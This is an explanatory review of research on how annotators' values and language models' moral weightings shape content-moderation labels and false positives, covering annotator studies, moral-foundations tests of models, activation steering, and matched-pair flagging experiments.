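*Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) shows that the same values can raise an annotator's ratings of some posts and lower their ratings of others. The team asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts. Five expressed prejudice against Black people, five contained swearwords but no slurs, and five were in African American English, a group of dialects that toxicity detectors often mistake for abuse. The participants also answered questions about their politics and attitudes. The table shows how their answers correlated with their ratings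 of offensiveness. A dash means the team found no significant correlation.

| Annotator's attitude | Anti-Black posts | Vulgar posts |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that hate speech does harm | 0.45 | – |
| Altruism | 0.38 | – |
| Traditionalism | −0.21 | 0.25 |
| Conservative politics | −0.37 | 0.17 |
| Support for free offensive speech | −0.39 | – |
| Racist beliefs | −0.51 | – |

The traditionalism scale measures how much a person values obedience, respect for elders, self-restraint and customs, so it is a rough stand-in for the authority foundation. Traditionalists were more lenient than others about racist posts and stricter about swearing. None of the attitudes predicted how offensive people found the posts in African American English, although people with racist beliefs were slightly more likely to call those posts racist (0.09).

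With only five posts of each kind, one unusual post could sway a result, so a second study used 571 posts, each rated by six annotators from a pool of 173. This is closer to how companies build training data. Annotators with more racist beliefs still rated anti-Black posts as less racist, but political leaning no longer had a significant effect on the ratings of those posts. Conservatives did rate posts in African American English as more offensive and more racist. Annotators who supported the freedom to say offensive things also rated these posts as more racist, so people who oppose restrictions on speech in principle are not always the most lenient annotators.

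Sap and colleagues then compared the annotators' ratings with Perspective's scores for the same 571 posts. For anti-Black posts, the scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of people who held more racist beliefs and at 0.17 with those of people who held fewer, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056). For posts in African American English, Perspective's scores were closer to the ratings of annotators who scored high on traditionalism and of those who scored low on altruism. The altruism scale covers equality and care for the weak, so this result fits poorly with the 2023 finding that Perspective agrees more with high-care annotators. The two comparisons used different posts, countries and measures of agreement, and Sap and colleagues call theirs a pilot. Together they give little support to any general claim about whose values Perspective reflects.

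Newer studies have confirmed that annotators' politics and identities affect labels. In *Hope vs. Hate* (2025), raters labelled comments on news about LGBTQ+ people, and their political leaning affected their labels more than whether they were LGBTQ+ themselves. *ModelCitizens* (2025) compared toxicity ratings by members of a targeted group with ratings by outsiders. Outsiders rated content about Asian people as less toxic than members did, but rated content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic.

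Some disagreements do not divide annotators by group. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, reanalysed four datasets, including Sap and colleagues' posts, and found that gender and ethnicity often account for sharply divided ratings. But for some comments with only five or six ratings, they found no possible group of three or more annotators whose members agreed with one another. They suspect that such small panels leave out the people who would reveal the pattern, and estimate that 20 annotators per comment, more than most moderation datasets have, would be enough for a reliable analysis.

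### Free speech against harm prevention

People who value liberty are missing from most of this evidence because the MFQ-2 has no liberty scale. A survey of 13,475 people in ten countries comes closest to filling the gap. In *Ideology and free speech values predict content moderation preferences*, Theocharis, Kosmidis and colleagues (2026) asked respondents to place themselves on a scale from 0 (free speech matters more) to 100 (protection from harm matters more). Respondents later read a post that attacked someone for their ethnicity, gender or sexual orientation, described people like the target as "filthy animals" and called for them to be punished. About 72% wanted the platform to remove the post or suspend the account, ranging from 56% in the United States to 82% in France.

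In every country, people who leaned towards free speech were less likely to want removal or suspension. Support for these measures differed between respondents at the 10th and 90th percentiles of the scale by 11 percentage points in Slovakia and by 30 in Sweden and the United States. Right-wing respondents were also less supportive of them in most countries, but political ideology made no detectable difference in Slovakia or South Africa.

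These differences are much larger than those Davani and colleagues found for care, partly because the question about free speech is so similar to the outcome it predicts. A person who says that preventing harm matters more than free speech is close to saying that harmful posts should be removed. The liberty foundation is also broader than free speech. The survey measured how people want a platform to respond to an obvious violation, because the post was modelled on an example in X's own rules. It did not test whether they would wrongly flag a permissible post, or whether they would judge a post that appeals to liberty differently from one that appeals to care.

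### How a majority vote passes on values

Most training datasets reduce several annotators' answers to one label by majority vote. Suppose a company is labelling 1,000 posts like the "petty tyrants" complaint about the slot-machine ban. In its pool of annotators, 70% think that such posts break the rule against hate speech and 30% think they are permissible. If one randomly chosen person labels each post, about 300 posts get the label "permissible". If three people vote on each post, the smaller group has at least two of the three votes only 21.6% of the time:

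$$3 \times 0.3^2 \times 0.7 + 0.3^3 = 0.216$$

About 216 posts are then labelled permissible. With nine voters per post, the number falls to about 99. Adding annotators makes the labels more consistent, but it also removes more of the minority's judgments.

Training can remove the disagreement that remains in the three-person labels. The posts are alike, so a moderator trained on these labels cannot distinguish the ones that got a lenient panel. If its scores match how often the labels flag such posts, it gives each one about 0.78. At a threshold of 0.5 it then flags all 1,000, although three in ten annotators would have allowed them.

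This passes on the larger group's values, but it produces a moral value skew only if that group judges one moral appeal more harshly than another. If the same 70% also objected to equally rude posts about ruined families, the moderator would flag both kinds alike.

Votes often settle disputes between annotators in HateXplain, a widely used dataset. Three crowd workers labelled each of its 20,148 posts as hateful, offensive or normal. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) reports that the annotators disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. In 42.6% of the disputed test posts, they were split only between hateful and offensive. On a forum that bans hate speech but tolerates rudeness, that distinction decides whether a post stays up.

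The crowd workers had marked the words that justified their labels, and 73% of the pairs who chose different labels had marked substantially overlapping words. They apparently saw the same evidence but applied different thresholds, so carelessness does not seem to be the main cause of their disagreements.

Muhumuza and colleagues then trained a small language model on the majority labels. It matched the majority on about 80% of the undisputed posts and 58% of the disputed ones. Its confidence still averaged 0.71 when it misclassified posts on the line between hateful and offensive, so a platform could not rely on low scores to find contested cases. HateXplain has no information about the annotators' values, and different sorts of people may have dissented on different posts, so the dataset cannot show that majority voting silenced any particular moral outlook.

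*Hope vs. Hate* offers more direct evidence that annotators' values carry over to models. Models fine-tuned on its labels reflected the raters' political affiliations, although the models agreed with one another more than raters with different politics did.

The effect of a majority vote depends on who is in the annotator pool, which researchers often don't know. Sap and colleagues note that some researchers have chosen crowd workers for their liberal politics. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), which compares human and language-model labels for anti-immigrant comments on TikTok, used the same six annotators throughout. The researchers did not screen them for political orientation, and acknowledge that the annotators' politics might have affected how they read the comments. A difference between human and model labels in such a study could come from the model or from the annotators'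 politics.

Using language models as annotators does not remove bias. *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (Giorgi, Cima and colleagues, 2024) compared human annotators with language models that had been given personas, meaning identities to adopt. The models were also biased, but in significantly different ways from the people. A company therefore cannot assume that a model with a conservative or religious persona will label content as conservative or religious annotators would.

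### Whether stricter annotators cause a skew

It is tempting to conclude from the care results that a pool of high-care annotators would produce a moderator that over-flags appeals to authority. The argument needs more than the studies measured. A simple model of an annotator's rating shows what is missing:

$$\text{rating} = \mu + \beta C + \gamma A + \delta\,(C \times A)$$

Here *C* is how far the annotator's care score lies above the average, and *A* is 1 for a post that appeals to authority and 0 for one that appeals to care. The constant *μ* is the rating that an average annotator gives a care post. The other terms separate three possible effects:

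- *β* is the extra strictness that comes with each point of care, whatever the post.
- *γ* is how much more offensive an average annotator finds authority posts.
- *δ* is any additional strictness that high-care annotators apply to authority posts in particular.

Davani and colleagues' figure of 0.14 is an estimate of general strictness, averaged over all their comments. They did not estimate *γ* or *δ*. If both are zero, a pool of annotators scoring one point higher on care rates both authority posts and care posts 0.14 higher, and the gap between them stays at zero.

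General strictness could still lead to unequal error rates if authority posts start out closer to the threshold for a violation. Suppose that a post counts as a violation when its average rating from annotators reaches 2, and that of 1,000 permissible posts of each kind, 10 care posts and 40 authority posts have averages between 1.86 and 2. Raising every rating by 0.14 would wrongly turn all of those posts into violations. More authority posts would be affected because they were already rated more harshly, perhaps for being blunter. Annotators who value care would therefore make more errors on authority posts by rating everything more strictly, without having anything against authority.

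The *δ* term is plausible, but its direction is hard to guess. An annotator who cares a lot about harm may dislike a demand for obedience because of what it does to the people who must obey, but may object more strongly to a care post that accuses a neighbour of hurting children. In Sap and colleagues' study, traditionalists were lenient about racism and strict about swearing, which shows that annotators' values can interact with the kind of post. About 40% of the effects that survived Maurer and colleagues' analysis of the 2023 data were also interactions, linking a trait of the annotator to particular kinds of words in the comment. Neither study sorted posts by moral appeal.

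*Learning Moral Diversity* found that annotators agree less when tagging authority, loyalty and purity than when tagging care and fairness. This does not show that they also disagree more about moderation decisions, because two people can disagree about whether a post appeals to authority and still agree that it breaks no rule.

The D3CODE data come closest to what is needed. About 500 of the comments were selected because an automatic tagger found moral sentiment in them. If they are spread evenly over the tagger's five foundations, each foundation has about 100 comments with at least 24 ratings each, or roughly 2,400 ratings, from people whose own moral values were recorded. Neither of the papers on these data reports how offensive people found the comments that appeal to each foundation.

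Davani and colleagues report only how much the regions disagreed. The regions disagreed less about comments with moral sentiment (0.31) than about comments that mention social groups (0.47) or randomly chosen comments (0.41), which the team drew mainly from disputed ones. Low disagreement could mean that all regions rated authority comments harshly or that all rated them mildly.

Anyone with access to the ratings could estimate *γ* and *δ* for authority and care, but the estimates would be provisional. The tagger was trained on tweets and may have mislabelled many of these comments. Participants also rated offensiveness rather than rule violations, and a forum can permit offensive posts. A proper test would have annotators with known moral values apply a written rule to pairs of posts that differ only in whether they appeal to authority or care. Researchers could then train one moderator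 on labels from high-care annotators and another on labels from low-care annotators, and compare how often each wrongly flags the posts that appeal to authority.

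## The moral weightings models express

Annotators' labels are only one way moral values could reach a moderation model. A general model such as GPT-4o, given a policy prompt and a post, also draws on whatever values it learned from its training text and from the later training that turned it into a chatbot. Researchers mostly measure the resulting moral weightings by giving models tests written for people.

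### Questionnaires and vignettes

Aksoy (2024), in *Whose Morality Do They Speak?*, gave the MFQ-2 to four models in eight languages. Aksoy prompted each model with each statement and asked it to rate, on a five-point scale, how well the statement described it. A model's score on a foundation is its average rating for that foundation's statements. Because a model can answer the same question differently each time, Aksoy repeated the questionnaire 100 times per language.

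The other common test is the Moral Foundations Vignettes, a set of short scenarios that Clifford and colleagues published in 2015. In each scenario, someone violates a single moral foundation, and the respondent rates how wrong the behaviour is from 0 to 4. For example, a boy laughs at an amputee on the subway (care), a girl takes the car after her curfew against her father's orders (authority), or a man tells his fiancée that she has to switch to his political party (liberty).

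Early results with the questionnaire differed. *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Abdulhai et al., 2023) compared models' scores on the original questionnaire with those of people from several societies. It found the models' scores fairly stable, but prompts could make a model answer like a liberal or a conservative, or stress one chosen foundation. *AI Psychometrics* (Pellert et al., 2024) tested older models and found that they put more weight on authority, loyalty and purity than politically moderate Americans do.

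### Harsher on harm, milder on disloyalty

The broadest comparison of newer models points the other way. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, put 116 of the vignettes to 21 models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. The human baseline came from the nationally representative sample of Americans who had rated the same vignettes for Clifford and colleagues. For each company *p* and foundation *f*, Kirgis averaged the gap between the models' rating *s* and the average human rating *h* over the set *Q* of relevant vignettes:

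$$\Delta_{f,p} = \frac{1}{|Q_{f,p}|}\sum_{q \in Q_{f,p}} \left(s_{q,p} - \bar{h}_q\right)$$

If people rate a vignette 2.4 on average and a company's models rate it 3.0, that vignette adds 0.6 to the sum.

The models ranked the kinds of violation in roughly the same order as people did. But on average they judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more severely than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity less severely. The gap was largest for loyalty violations, which OpenAI's models rated especially low. Kirgis plots the gaps, with confidence intervals, but does not state their sizes.

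Kirgis also reduced each model's ratings to a point on a two-dimensional map and plotted the human average alongside them. For almost every company, the larger and more capable models were further from the human average, giving less weight to loyalty and authority and more to care, fairness and liberty. Models from Meta, DeepSeek and xAI were closer to the human average. The newest models in the sample date from the first half of 2025, so the trend may not have continued.

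Kirgis suggests a less political explanation for the loyalty gap, which is that loyalty often conflicts with honesty, a value companies train models to hold. In one loyalty vignette, an employee jokes with competitors about his company's bad year. The study cannot show which stage of training produced the differences, and it used only one set of vignettes and one human sample.

Oliver, Crawley and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines*, checked whether such ratings repeat. They gave 90 vignettes to six models, five times each in different orders. All six rated violations of care and fairness as more wrong than violations of the three binding foundations, by between 0.53 points (Grok 3) and 0.93 points (Claude). This is weaker support for Kirgis than it looks, because the study had no human comparison group and people also find some of these violations worse than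 others.

Its main contribution is on reliability, measured with an intraclass correlation, which is 1 if a model gives each vignette the same rating every time. The overall correlation ranged from 0.51 for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 0.77 for GPT-4. It was between 0.60 and 0.90 for sanctity, but only between 0.05 and 0.57 for loyalty. A single answer is therefore least reliable for loyalty, which is also the foundation where Kirgis found the largest gap. This may be partly because the models gave most loyalty vignettes similarly low ratings, which left few differences between vignettes to measure.

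### A questionnaire with the opposite result

In *Investigating Political and Demographic Associations in Large Language Models*, Smith-Vaniz, Lyon and colleagues (2025) found no consistent liberal or conservative lean when they compared four models' pooled answers with those that American liberals and conservatives gave in the 2009 study by Graham, Haidt and Nosek. The models (GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a DeepSeek chat model and an uncensored version of Vicuna) rated their agreement with moral statements on a six-point scale.

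| Foundation | Models' average minus liberals' | Models' average minus conservatives' |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| Fairness | 0.29 | 0.97 |
| Loyalty | 0.95 | 0.66 |
| Authority | 1.30 | 0.48 |
| Purity | 1.70 | 0.65 |

The models agreed with every kind of statement more than either group did, including statements about authority. Smith-Vaniz and colleagues suspect that models may simply tend to agree when answering such scales. Their paper also describes a scale from 1 to 6 but quotes a final prompt with a scale from 0 to 5, so a coding mismatch could have shifted every gap between the models and the groups by a point.

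Either problem would raise or lower all the foundations together, so the differences between foundations are more informative. The models endorse every foundation more than conservatives do, by a fairly even 0.5 to 1.0 points. Their gap with liberals is far larger for authority and purity than for care. The models' profile therefore resembles that of conservatives, and their default answers also differed little from those they gave when told to answer as a conservative. But conservatives, unlike liberals, endorse all five foundations about equally, so a model that agrees with nearly everything will have the same flat profile, whatever it learned about authority in training.

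A general tendency to give high ratings cannot explain Kirgis's result in the same way, because the models in that study were harsher than people on some moral foundations and milder on others. Kirgis's study is therefore the better evidence on how models weight the foundations relative to each other, although the two studies also tested mostly different models.

Both results could change with the format of the questions. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) reversed the order of the answer options, and most of their 17 models changed a substantial share of their answers. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" was enough to change models' judgments on moral dilemmas.

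The evidence on liberty conflicts too. Kirgis's models condemned violations of liberty more than people did, but the six American and Chinese models in *The Morality of Probability* (2025) consistently marked down libertarian choices across 18 dilemmas. These findings could both be true, because someone can object to a man bullying his fiancée over politics without believing that adults should be free to gamble as they like. The resident who wrote about slot machines was appealing to that freedom to gamble.

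### What models expect other people to value

If a platform asks a model to apply a particular country's standards instead of its own, the model needs an accurate picture of what people there care about. Zewail, Figueroa, Graham and Atari tested whether models have one in *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026. *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the researchers had survey answers from 90,802 people in 48 countries and asked several GPT models to predict how the average person in each country would answer the same questions. They ran similar tests on Llama and Gemini models.

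The models overestimated the moral concerns of people in Western countries such as the United States and Australia, and underestimated those of people in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. The errors were largest for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. Across countries, the models tended to overestimate care and underestimate purity. In a check against 4,666 new participants from nine countries, prompting the models in local languages did not remove the bias against non-Western countries. The surveys ran online, so the participants may be more educated and globally connected than other people in their countries.

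A model could make these errors about other people's values regardless of its own answers to the questionnaire. The errors suggest that a model told to moderate from the perspective of Indonesian users might treat an ordinary local appeal to purity as more extreme than those users do, though nobody has tested this.

### Foundations inside the model

If a model's answers shift with the format of the question, it might have no stable moral concepts at all and only imitate moral talk. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, looked for such concepts inside 14 models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and at each layer it represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, called activations. The team fed in about 200 vignettes per foundation and recorded the activations at the last token.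 To find a direction for authority at a given layer, they subtracted the average for the contrasting scenarios from the average for the authority scenarios:

$$v_{\text{authority}} = \bar{h}_{\text{authority}} - \bar{h}_{\text{contrast}}$$

The contrast was either the other foundations or breaches of mere convention, such as refusing to replace an old rotary phone.

They then tested the directions on comments from Trager and colleagues' labelled Reddit corpus. If the authority direction captures the concept, comments that people tagged as appealing to authority should lie further along it than other comments. This held for all five foundations in all seven models that had not yet been trained as chatbots. But the groups were only 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations apart, so they overlapped heavily.

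The location of the foundations varies between models. In two Llama models, the internal features that best matched the directions were concentrated in the middle, around layers 15 to 19. They appeared mainly in the early and late layers of one Qwen model, and near the end of a larger one. Chatbot training also affected the models differently. It sharpened the care direction in Llama 3.1 8B but the sanctity direction in Mistral 7B, and it blurred all five directions in Qwen2.5 7B.

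Before chatbot training, authority was the moral foundation that the models separated most clearly from the rest. This is consistent with the low weight that Kirgis found for it, because a model, like an annotator, can recognise an appeal to authority and still give it little weight.

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) examined three smaller models and included liberty, which Yu and colleagues left out. For each of six foundations, Reblitz-Richardson trained a simple classifier to distinguish moral sentences from matched neutral ones. The six directions were distinct but related, with an average cosine similarity of 0.26 (1 means identical and 0 unrelated), compared with 0.013 for a set of non-moral concepts. They did not group into individualizing and binding foundations, but the test for that grouping was very weak because, with only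 six foundations, its p-value could not fall below 0.10.

To find out whether the directions affect what a model writes, Yu and colleagues added a multiple of one to the activations while the model answered the MFQ-2:

$$h' = h + \alpha\, v_{\text{authority}}$$

A positive *α* should raise the model's authority score and a negative one should lower it. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the score changed almost linearly with *α*. The same interventions shifted answers about political ideology, and the binding foundations were linked to conservatism, as they are in people. The directions therefore influence the model's answers, at least on questionnaires, but the team did not steer a model while it was moderating.

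### From weightings to flags

Suppose a forum uses a model that gives authority little weight, as most of the models Kirgis studied did. Two residents in the slot-machine dispute again write permissible posts. One writes, "The council has decided. Decent people respect that." The other calls the councillors petty tyrants.

One prediction is that this weighting carries over into moderation. The model would give little weight to a demand for respect as justification for a harsh post, so it would classify the post as bullying and score it closer to a violation. It would also score posts that call officials "petty tyrants" more leniently, because it rates defying officials as less wrong than most people do. It would therefore flag too many appeals to authority and relatively few attacks on it.

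The opposite prediction is that the weighting does not affect moderation. The forum's rule bans threats and hate speech, and neither post contains any, so a model that follows the rule allows both posts. Its low authority score would then describe only how it answers questions about morality.

No known study has compared models' questionnaire or vignette scores with the content they flag. The nearest evidence comes from Jung and colleagues, who scored models on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and then asked them for advice on realistic dilemmas, such as whether to stand up to an authority figure. GPT-4o judged whether each piece of advice upheld the foundation at stake. If the questionnaire measured something that guides behaviour, models with higher authority scores should have advised deference more often. Across the foundations, the correlations between scores and advice were weak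 or negative.

This favours the second prediction, but only slightly. The comparison covered 16 models because one of the 17 could not follow the instructions for the advice task. With so few models, a measured correlation of zero is compatible with a true one of about 0.5 in either direction. Advice is also a different task from moderation. Deciding whether a post breaks a rule is more like rating how wrong a described act is, so vignette scores might predict flags better than questionnaire scores do. Oliver and colleagues cite earlier work in which models' scores on the two instruments did not correlate, so one instrument may predict flags even if the other does not.

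To decide between the predictions, a researcher could use steering to strengthen and weaken the authority direction in an open model while it judges matched pairs of authority and care posts. If the gap in flag rates between the two versions changes with *α*, the weighting affects moderation. If the questionnaire score changes but the gap does not, the second prediction is right, at least for that model and rule. The researcher would have to check that steering had not made the model worse at recognising which appeal a post makes.

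### Socially desirable answers

Companies train chatbots on human preferences, and people tend to prefer answers that sound decent. This could produce *social-desirability bias*, a tendency to give the acceptable answer instead of the accurate one. On a questionnaire, the acceptable answer is often to condemn cruelty. In moderation, the acceptable answer is less clear, so the bias might lead a model either to avoid the label "hate speech" because it sounds ugly or to apply it freely because withholding it could seem tolerant of hate.

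Kotte (2026), in *Two Wrongs, No Right*, found both over-flagging and under-flagging when three 7-billion-parameter models labelled tweets. Human annotators labelled 43% of the 500 tweets in the hate speech test as hateful. Mistral wrongly labelled 60.4% of the rest as hate speech, and Qwen2.5 53.3%. In a separate test of offensive language, Zephyr missed 72.9% of the offensive tweets and wrongly labelled only 3.1% of the others as offensive.

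Zephyr labelled 43.0% of the tweets as hateful, which was exactly the right share, but only because its errors cancelled out. It missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and wrongly labelled 23.9% of the others as hateful. The same cancellation could hide a moral value skew from an auditor who compares only a moderator's overall flag rate with the human rate.

Kotte's results fit the idea that alignment training shapes these errors but do not establish it. The three models differ in their original training data as well as their later training, and Kotte did not test versions from before alignment. Yu and colleagues compared models before and after chatbot training, but they compared only internal representations, not labels. If social desirability is the cause, it affects flags differently across models, making one too lenient and two too strict.

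All three models underestimated how many of a set of 280 tweets opposed abortion. Human annotators judged 67.5% to be against it, compared with 43.9% for both Mistral and Qwen2.5 and 27.9% for Zephyr. All three models classed too many tweets as neutral. Alternative prompts, including one that stressed safety and one that asked for reasoning first, did not bring any model close to the human figure. The models were asked to identify each tweet's stance, not to decide whether to flag it. A moderator that mistakes firm opposition for neutrality might even flag such posts less often, because it misses how strongly they are worded.

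## Words, topics and moral language that trigger flags

Nobody appears to have measured how often moderators wrongly flag posts that appeal to each moral foundation, including liberty. One study that came close, *Mapping Election Toxicity on Social Media across Issue, Ideology, and Psychosocial Dimensions* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), ran OpenAI's moderation endpoint on 726,566 X posts from the five weeks around the 2024 US presidential election. The endpoint flagged 110,413 posts (15.2%), mostly for harassment. The team then used a moral tagger to look for five foundations, but only in the flagged posts. Because they didn't tag the other 616,153, the results don't show what share of posts appealing to authority, for example, the endpoint flagged.

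Running the same tagger on the remaining posts would give a flag rate for each of the five foundations. Calculating false positive rates would also require people to check a sample of posts against the rules, since the team had no human judgments of which flags were mistakes. Neither set of rates would include liberty, because the team didn't tag it.

### The moral content of hateful posts

Other datasets record which foundations occur in posts that people have labelled hateful or toxic. In *MFTCXplain*, the collection of 3,000 tweets in English, Italian, Persian and Portuguese, the most common moral labels on hateful tweets were harm and degradation, the "vices" of care and sanctity. Violations of fairness and loyalty were also common in the Portuguese and Persian tweets. *Analyzing Toxicity in Open Source Software Communications Using Psycholinguistics* (2024) reports that an earlier study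 of toxic discussions on the programming site GitHub found the same two foundations most often, frequently in threads containing insults.

This does not mean that moderators are most likely to flag appeals to care and sanctity, because a tweet labeled "harm" does not always appeal to care. The annotators gave that label to a hateful tweet telling supporters of gun control to hurt themselves, and also to a harmless one that did appeal to care: "No one should suffer just because they're different."

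The way researchers collect tweets also affects the pattern. Nearly half of the tweets in *MFTCXplain* are hateful because the paper sought them out. *MFTCXplain* took its English tweets from collections that other annotators had already labelled as offensive or hateful, then applied a stricter definition that classed 310 as hateful and 394 as not. The "harmless" English tweets are therefore mostly near misses, which would be useful for testing a moderator but do not represent ordinary posts. Accusations of cheating were more common in these tweets than in the hateful ones.

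Even a representative set of toxic posts would not reveal how risky each appeal is. The chance that a moderator flags a post with appeal *a* also depends on how common the appeal is among all posts:

$$P(\text{flag}\mid a) = \frac{P(a\mid \text{flag})\times P(\text{flag})}{P(a)}$$

Suppose a forum has 6,000 posts that appeal to care and 500 that appeal to authority, and a moderator flags 600 of the care posts and 150 of the authority posts. The moderator has flagged 10% of the care posts and 30% of the authority posts, but someone who sees only the flagged posts might conclude that care posts are four times as likely to be flagged. Some of the flags will be correct, so the false positive rates could differ from these flag rates.

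A Brazilian dataset has most of the data needed to properly compare flag rates across moral foundations. In *Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection with Moral Rationales*, Vargas, Trager and colleagues (2026) labelled 7,000 Instagram comments from politicians' accounts for five foundations. Half of the comments are offensive. The team checked whether its models confused harmless comments that mention groups, such as women or evangelical Christians, with hateful comments, but did not repeat the check for foundations. Anyone could do so by running a moderator on the 3,500 inoffensive comments and comparing how often it flags comments with each moral label.

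Vargas and colleagues also trained a hate speech classifier to give more attention to words that annotators had marked as morally important. This could backfire if the classifier learned to treat moral vocabulary as a sign of hate. The classifier got about 638 of 700 test comments right, compared with 632 without the extra training. Its score for distinguishing harmless mentions of groups from hateful comments hardly changed (0.969 against 0.972, where 1 is perfect). That is mildly reassuring about mentions of groups, but these totals could hide a rise in false positives for one moral foundation.

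### A filter that rejected pro-police hashtags

In the side experiment for *Beyond Human Judgment*, Skorski and Landowska sent tweets from the labelled Twitter corpus to Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for running OpenAI models. The service's filter rejected about 10% of the tweets as abusive or sexual. The example they published ends with hashtags that support the police and oppose bail. The filter rated it high severity for hate and medium for violence.

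The filter may have penalised the tweet for its wording rather than its appeal to authority. The tweet calls its targets Black "thugs" and accuses them of a "terror campaign". A hate speech filter could well reject those words with no hashtags, or with hashtags that criticise the police.

The example also does not show what the other rejected tweets were like. Skorski and Landowska chose it to illustrate a refusal and do not report how many pro-police tweets passed the filter or how many rejected tweets appealed to care. They could find out, because annotators had already tagged the corpus for moral foundations. If the whole corpus went through the filter, more than 3,000 tweets were rejected, enough to compare the common foundations. The result would apply to this filter rather than to language models in general, since moderation affected less than 1% of the data for the models in the main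 study.

### False positives with and without offensive words

Some posts are wrongly flagged because they contain rude words. For *Watch Your Language* (2023), two people reviewed 100 comments that GPT-4 wrongly called toxic and attributed 34 of the errors to profanity, slurs or stereotypes, some of them neutral or positive in context. In 28% of cases, the reviewers agreed with GPT-4 rather than with the original label. They also reviewed 100 toxic comments that GPT-4 missed, and found that it tended not to flag comments it classed as opinions, especially those phrased as questions. The wording of a moral appeal may therefore greatly affect whether it is flagged. "Gambling is filth" and "Is gambling good for the soul?" both appeal to sanctity, but only the first contains a word that could pass for abuse.

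Wang and colleagues measured how many false positives occur in comments without explicit insults, slurs or swearwords. They collected comments that annotators had not marked as toxic, offensive or hateful from three datasets, Civil Comments (news sites), SBIC (Reddit, Twitter and hate sites) and IsHate (several platforms). They used GPT-4o-mini to sort the comments by whether they contained such words, then used GPT-4o to classify each comment as toxic or not toxic.

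| Dataset | Wrongly flagged, with an offensive term | Wrongly flagged, without one | Share of false positives without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | 674 of 1,381 (49%) | 1,589 of 28,619 (5.6%) | 70% |
| SBIC | 2,315 of 6,462 (36%) | 1,686 of 23,457 (7.2%) | 42% |
| IsHate | 3,122 of 4,264 (73%) | 1,080 of 13,605 (7.9%) | 26% |

GPT-4o was five to nine times as likely to flag a harmless comment if it contained an offensive term. But most comments contained no offensive terms, and such comments made up 42% of the false positives across the three datasets. Their share fell to 24% when GPT-4o rated toxicity from 1 to 5 and only scores of 4 or more counted as flags. Wang and colleagues describe the share as roughly half under both methods, which overstates the second result. All 11 models they tested on Civil Comments flagged harmless comments with offensive terms more often than those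 without.

Some of these false positives are debatable. "Just say no to knuckle dragging hunters in 2016" appears among the harmless comments without offensive terms, but many hunters would take it as an insult.

### The contexts models imagine

To find out what else triggers flags, Wang and colleagues first asked the models to explain their mistakes. The answers were formulaic, typically stating that the writer wanted to belittle someone. GPT-5, a newer model, gave no reasoning in one test, even with its reasoning mode on.

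The team therefore used an indirect method on GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 8B. For each model, they took harmless comments that it had flagged, all shorter than ten words and without offensive terms. They then asked the model who had probably written each comment and in what situation. For "Silence would suit you better", GPT-4 Turbo described someone replying in a heated debate on an online forum. Each model produced between 1,210 and 5,000 scenarios. Software grouped them into 17 recurring topics, such as politics, debate and education, and the researchers added eight more on race, gender and political party.

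They next measured how much of each topic the model had added. An embedding model, which converts text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, compared the topic's keywords with the comment and with the scenario. The relevance gap is the difference between the two similarities:

$$g = \text{similarity}(\text{topic}, \text{scenario}) - \text{similarity}(\text{topic}, \text{comment})$$

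If a comment has a similarity of 0.10 to politics and the imagined scenario has 0.35, the gap is 0.25. To summarise the gaps for topic *t* and model *m*, the team took the share of comments with a positive gap and subtracted the share with a negative one. They call the result the Topic Amplification Index:

$$I(t,m) = P(g > 0) - P(g < 0)$$

The team estimated both shares from a smooth curve fitted to the gaps. If the scenario is closer to the topic than the comment is in 70% of cases and further away in 30%, the index is 0.4. The index does not measure the size of the gaps, so a tiny shift towards politics counts as much as a large one.

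A model might also imagine politics behind every comment, including those it judges correctly. Wang and colleagues therefore generated scenarios for 5,000 harmless comments that each model had passed, and subtracted the index for these correct decisions from the index for the false positives:

$$\Delta I(t,m) = I_{\text{fp}}(t,m) - I_{\text{tn}}(t,m)$$

A topic's contrast is its index for wrongly flagged comments minus its index for correctly passed ones, so indices of 0.4 and 0.1 would give a contrast of 0.3. In the experiment, debate, conspiracy and politics had strongly positive contrasts for all three models. Workplace and healthcare were only weakly positive, and education was negative. The contrast was larger for the political parties than for race or gender. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest false positive rate of the three models but some of the strongest associations, particularly with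 debate, conspiracy and politics.

This does not establish that political associations cause the flags. Wang and colleagues warn that an imagined scenario is not a record of how the model reached its verdict. "Silence would suit you better" sounds like part of an argument to most readers, so its hostile tone could explain both the flag and the imagined debate. One of the three sample scenarios in the prompt also featured a politician, which may have encouraged political answers. But the team used the same prompt for both sets of comments, so comparing the sets should remove some of this influence.

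### Adding a topic to the same comment

In the matched-pair experiment described earlier, Wang and colleagues put short introductions before 5,000 harmless comments. This avoids the problem of tone because the comments stay the same. One of the five introductions was neutral ("In a discussion about something, someone commented:"), and the other four named a topic and a speaker. The table gives the false positive rate with the neutral introduction and the change in percentage points with the others.

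| Introduction | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral (false positive rate) | 0.60% | 0.98% | 5.56% |
| Politics, a politician | +0.26 | +0.90 | +0.60 |
| Workplace, a colleague | +0.14 | +0.36 | −0.54 |
| Politics, a Democrat | 0.00 | +0.38 | +0.18 |
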